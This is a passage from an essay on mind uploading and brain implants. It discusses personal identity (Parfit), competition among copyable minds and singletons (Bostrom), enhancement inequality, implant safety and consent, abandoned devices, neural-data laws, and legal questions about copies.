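Schneider has taken different positions on whether an upload would be conscious. Another Nautilus article quotes her as saying flatly that it wouldn't. But Schneider (2019), in *The Future of the Mind*, prefers to wait and see, and suggests that medical implants could provide evidence. If a chip replaces part of the brain that supports consciousness and the patient notices nothing missing, chips of that kind can presumably support consciousness. But a patient whose chip copied the neurons perfectly would report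 nothing missing whether or not the chip supported consciousness, a point Chalmers's thought experiment depends on.

### Parfit on what matters

If Derek Parfit was right in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), it may not matter much whether someone who integrates with a machine remains the same person. Suppose surgeons transplant each half of a man's brain into a new body, and both patients wake up with his memories and character. If only one half had survived the operation, we would say the man had survived. But he can't be two people, and neither patient has a better claim than the other to be him. So he is neither of them, and strictly speaking he no longer exists.

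Parfit thought it absurd to regard this as being as bad as death, since everything the man could want from survival has happened twice. He concluded that what matters is psychological continuity and connectedness, which he called relation R, rather than identity. A person has this relation to someone who remembers her life, carries out her intentions and shares her character.

The argument assumes that one person can't be identical to two. It also assumes that whether the man has what matters depends on his relation to each patient, not on whether the other patient exists. People who think that Dave survives as whichever later being is closest to him may deny the second assumption, because on their view DigiDave's status depends on whether BioDave is still alive.

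For Parfit, a destructive scan could be about as good as ordinary survival if the copy was accurate. The 50 upgrades would be more worrying, because connectedness comes in degrees and little of it would be left. But a woman of 80 has also lost most of what she was at five, and few people mourn that loss. Whether such a loss is bad depends on what has replaced the things that were lost.

### What competition might remove

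In "The Future of Human Evolution" (2004), Bostrom considers what might happen if minds that can copy and edit themselves compete for resources. He describes two bad outcomes, either of which could happen without anyone wanting it.

In one outcome, uploaded people replace parts of their minds with better parts. An upload who is bad at arithmetic buys a standard arithmetic module, then does the same for vision, language and planning. This is like Dave's operation, except that each new part improves on the original instead of faithfully copying it. If the standard modules aren't conscious, the result could be a world full of intelligent activity with nobody to enjoy it. In the other outcome, minds may stay conscious, but they work all the time. Games, jokes, music and affection disappear wherever they bring no advantage.

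Bostrom thinks activities such as dancing and joking have been useful. People may enjoy them partly because doing them well shows health and intelligence to possible mates and allies. Minds that could inspect one another directly would have easier ways to judge these qualities.

Copying could make this kind of selection very fast. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 99 of every 100 minds spend a little of their income on play, and the other spends it all on copying itself. In each round of copying, the minds that never play double in number, while the playful ones can only afford to multiply by 1.9. After about 90 rounds, half of all minds never play. After about 180, only 1 in 100 still plays. Getting halfway would take more than 2,200 years if a round took 25 years, like a human generation, but seven and a half years if a round took a month.

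Some human traits would probably survive because they are useful. Curiosity helps minds learn, and affection may help them cooperate. But competition would preserve only the useful part of each trait, so a mind might stay fond of its business partners but stop caring about a grandfather who couldn't help it compete. Consciousness might not survive either, since nobody knows whether a mind that can reflect on itself needs it.

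Schneider mentions a commercial reason to remove consciousness even if it doesn't harm performance. Forcing conscious machines to work for people would look like slavery, so AI companies might engineer consciousness out. An employer of uploaded workers could have the same motive.

Minds with human values could also imitate their rivals for a time, working as hard as anyone until the competition ended and playing afterward, since keeping a plan to play later takes very few resources. This requires great patience, and the plan must survive a long period in which acting on it is always a mistake. It also fails if the rivals win by using up whatever these minds wanted to save.

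Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, calls the general danger an evolutionary future, one that competition pushes in a direction almost nobody would have chosen. He gives two reasons why life today may make it seem less likely than it is. Most people now live well above subsistence, so societies can sustain some inefficient habits. Technology also changes so quickly that competition has no time to weed out practices poorly suited to it. If growth and invention eventually slowed, both protections would weaken.

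### Coordination and its dangers

Bostrom proposes changing what competition rewards. In the example, a tax could slow the growth of the minds that never play to the same rate as the others, which would keep their share of the population constant. But the taxed minds could move somewhere without the tax, and from there they would soon outnumber everyone else. He therefore argues that under some conditions only a globally coordinated policy would work. It would have to begin while minds that value play still had the power to impose it.

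In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) defines a singleton as a world order with one decision-making agency at the top, which can prevent any threat to its own supremacy. A democratic world republic, a dictatorship or a superintelligent machine could be a singleton. Even a moral code might count if it spread to everyone and its followers enforced it. A singleton could allow great variety among people within a few fixed rules.

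Bostrom himself raises the main objection. If a country adopts a ruinous policy today, its people may emigrate, its neighbours may overtake it, and reformers can point to somewhere better. A bad singleton would face none of these checks, and he adds that surveillance and mind control might let it last forever. Integration would make this worse, since a government that could write to its citizens' brains might be able to suppress dissent without arresting anyone.

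A singleton would also have to choose whose values to protect. If a world government had fixed human values in 1700, it would probably have kept slavery. A rule that prevents competition from changing people's values could also prevent people from changing their minds for good reasons. A rule might be able to stop the first kind of change and allow the second, but it would be difficult to write, and a mistake could be permanent.

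Assadi adds two alternatives to a world government. Independent states could coordinate closely enough to ban practices that none of them wants, or defence could become so much easier than attack that a community could fall behind its rivals without being conquered. If each of the three has a 50 per cent chance of happening, assuming the others don't, the probability that none happens is 12.5 per cent. If each has an 80 per cent chance, it is 0.8 per cent. So a person has to be very confident in at least one of them to dismiss the danger. Assadi also warns that trying to prevent the danger might fail or create new risks.

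### Enhancement for those who can pay

Competition between minds could begin long before anyone uploads their mind. Living humans vary little in intelligence compared with the gap between humans and the next cleverest species. Korinek and Stiglitz argue that the differences between people could grow if intelligence can be bought. The rich would have a strong incentive to buy enhancements, partly because other rich people might otherwise overtake them. People who couldn't afford the latest version would have to use whatever was in the public domain.

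If patents keep each enhancement expensive for 20 years, faster progress would widen the gap between the best enhancement and the free version. The free version would be 16 times weaker if the best available enhancement doubles in power every five years, and about 1,000 times weaker if it doubles every two years.

Korinek and Stiglitz think that enhanced humans could eventually become so different that economists might as well treat them as a separate species. Everyone else would be in much the same position as people competing with autonomous machines. They cite the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who calls the two groups "the gods" and "the useless". In *Homo Deus* (2016), Harari describes a "useless class" of people who are unemployable, not just unemployed. He also suggests that elites may not bother to upgrade people they don't need as soldiers or workers.

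The money that rich democracies spend on pensioners is evidence against Harari's suggestion. Korinek and Stiglitz compare enhancement to healthcare, which some countries treat as a right and others ration more by price, and countries could make different choices about enhancement too. The comparison isn't very reassuring for the world as a whole, because in the United Nations figures they cite, people in the richest countries live two-thirds longer than people in the poorest.

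Keeping a modified minority relevant wouldn't answer the question most people are asking. If 1 per cent of 8 billion people enhanced themselves and stayed useful, the other 7.92 billion would still be redundant. They might rather depend on enhanced humans than on machines, since the enhanced would once have been children and might have unmodified parents and cousins. But Bernal expected loyalty to unmodified people to weaken with time, and it would presumably weaken faster if the enhanced married and worked only among themselves.

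### Choosing when refusal is costly

Giving everyone free access to implants would deal with the inequality, but it would make life harder for people who don't want one. Although an employer can't reasonably demand a device that only millionaires can afford, a worker who refused a free one might seem stubborn.

Assadi's main historical example shows how much pressure people can face without anyone giving an order. Early farmers were less healthy and worse fed than the hunter-gatherers around them, but farming fed more people per acre, so farmers usually won fights over land. Hunter-gatherers could take up farming, move away or die. Some presumably decided to farm, but it would be odd to say that humanity chose agriculture.

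A person who gets a brain implant because she will otherwise lose her home is making a decision, and nobody should stop her on the grounds that she isn't free. But we learn little from her decision about whether she wants an implant. She could refuse more easily if she had a decent income without a job that requires the implant, and if she could still see a doctor, open a bank account and vote without it. A guaranteed income is an alternative to integration, but it may also be needed to make integration voluntary.

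Governments could also ban some enhancements. Korinek and Stiglitz point out that sport strictly regulates performance-enhancing drugs, while most other fields don't. Bans are easier to maintain in sport because rival athletes have to enter the same events and accept the same rules. A bank in a country that banned implants would still have to compete with banks in countries that allowed them.

Schneider wants the public and individuals, not AI companies, to decide the future of the mind. She compares relying on the companies' own ethics boards to having a fox guard a henhouse. Public debate would help people understand what they were agreeing to, but it would do little for someone whose competitors had already agreed to integrate with machines.

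### Safety, consent and support for implants

Healthy people have more to lose from an implant than paralysed patients do. If an implant caused a serious infection or bleed in 1 per cent of users, there would be 10,000 cases among a million healthy customers. Regulators would therefore need separate trials on healthy people. But American doctors are allowed to use an approved device for unapproved purposes, so enhancement could begin without such trials.

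Consent is harder to define when the device changes the person who gives it. In 2004, Albert Leentjens and colleagues described a Dutch patient with severe Parkinson's disease whose brain stimulator relieved his symptoms but made him manic enough to need psychiatric care. With the stimulator off, he was bedridden but could think clearly about his treatment. His doctors asked him to decide while it was off, and he chose to have it on and live in a psychiatric hospital.

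The doctors could at least switch off his stimulator and ask him, but someone who had replaced part of her brain might have no earlier state to go back to. A sensible rule would be to make changes in stages, wait between them, and keep each one reversible for as long as possible.

People with implants also need somebody to maintain the devices. The American company Second Sight made retinal implants that gave blind people a crude form of vision, using a camera on a pair of glasses and electrodes in the eye. More than 350 people received one. The company stopped making its Argus II implant in 2019, came close to bankruptcy in 2020 and laid off most of its staff. In 2022, *IEEE Spectrum* reported that users could no longer count on repairs or spare parts. One user, Ross Doerr, needed an MRI scan but couldn't reach anyone at the company to ask whether he could have one with the implant.

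Rita Leggett, an Australian woman, had an implant that warned her of epileptic seizures, and she came to feel that it was part of her. When its maker, NeuroVista, ran out of money, she tried to keep the device but had to have it removed, even though it still worked. She grieved for it and said that she had lost part of herself.

These patients could return to the lives they had before, though with real losses. A worker whose job, memory and friendships all depended on an implant might not be able to. Governments could require manufacturers to pay into a fund that would support users if a manufacturer went bankrupt, and to deposit their software and designs where another firm could use them. These requirements would make implants more expensive, and they might not work for a device that only a few specialists understood.

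### Access to brain data and rules for copies

Some governments have passed laws on brain data. Chile amended its constitution in 2021 to protect brain activity and information drawn from it. Two years later, its supreme court ordered the American company Emotiv to delete data that its headset had collected from a former senator, Guido Girardi. In 2024, Colorado and California added neural data to the sensitive information that their privacy laws protect.

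These laws have large gaps. Colorado's law covers neural data only when someone uses it, or intends to use it, for identification, so it might not apply to a company that uses the data to learn how a customer feels. California's definition of neural data excludes anything a company infers from nonneural sources, such as eye movements. Privacy laws also mostly restrict what companies can collect, and they weren't designed for devices that could change what a person wants.

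In November 2025, UNESCO's member states adopted a recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology. It calls on governments to protect mental privacy and freedom of thought, advises against non-medical use of the technology in children, and warns employers against using it to monitor productivity. This addresses some of the pressure a worker might face, but the recommendation isn't binding. Stopping employers from preferring applicants who think faster would also be much harder than telling them not to read workers' brains.

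A law for copied minds would have to begin with the dispute between BioDave and DigiDave. The company in *Mindscan* gave everything to the copy, while most people would instinctively favour the original. If Parfit is right, neither has a special claim, and a court might divide the house between them, as it does in a divorce. Dave could settle this in advance with a contract, but DigiDave wouldn't yet exist to agree to it. Dave's wife and creditors would also have an interest.

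Dividing votes among a person's copies would be harder than dividing a house. If every copy could vote, a candidate could win an election by copying himself a million times, but if copies couldn't vote, most of the population might eventually have no say in how they were governed. A state could require people to get a permit before making copies and to give each copy enough money to live on. It would also have to decide whether switching off a copy is murder, and whether keeping a backup makes any difference. Schneider would presumably say that the backup is somebody else, while a patternist would say that the copy had lost only what happened since the last save.
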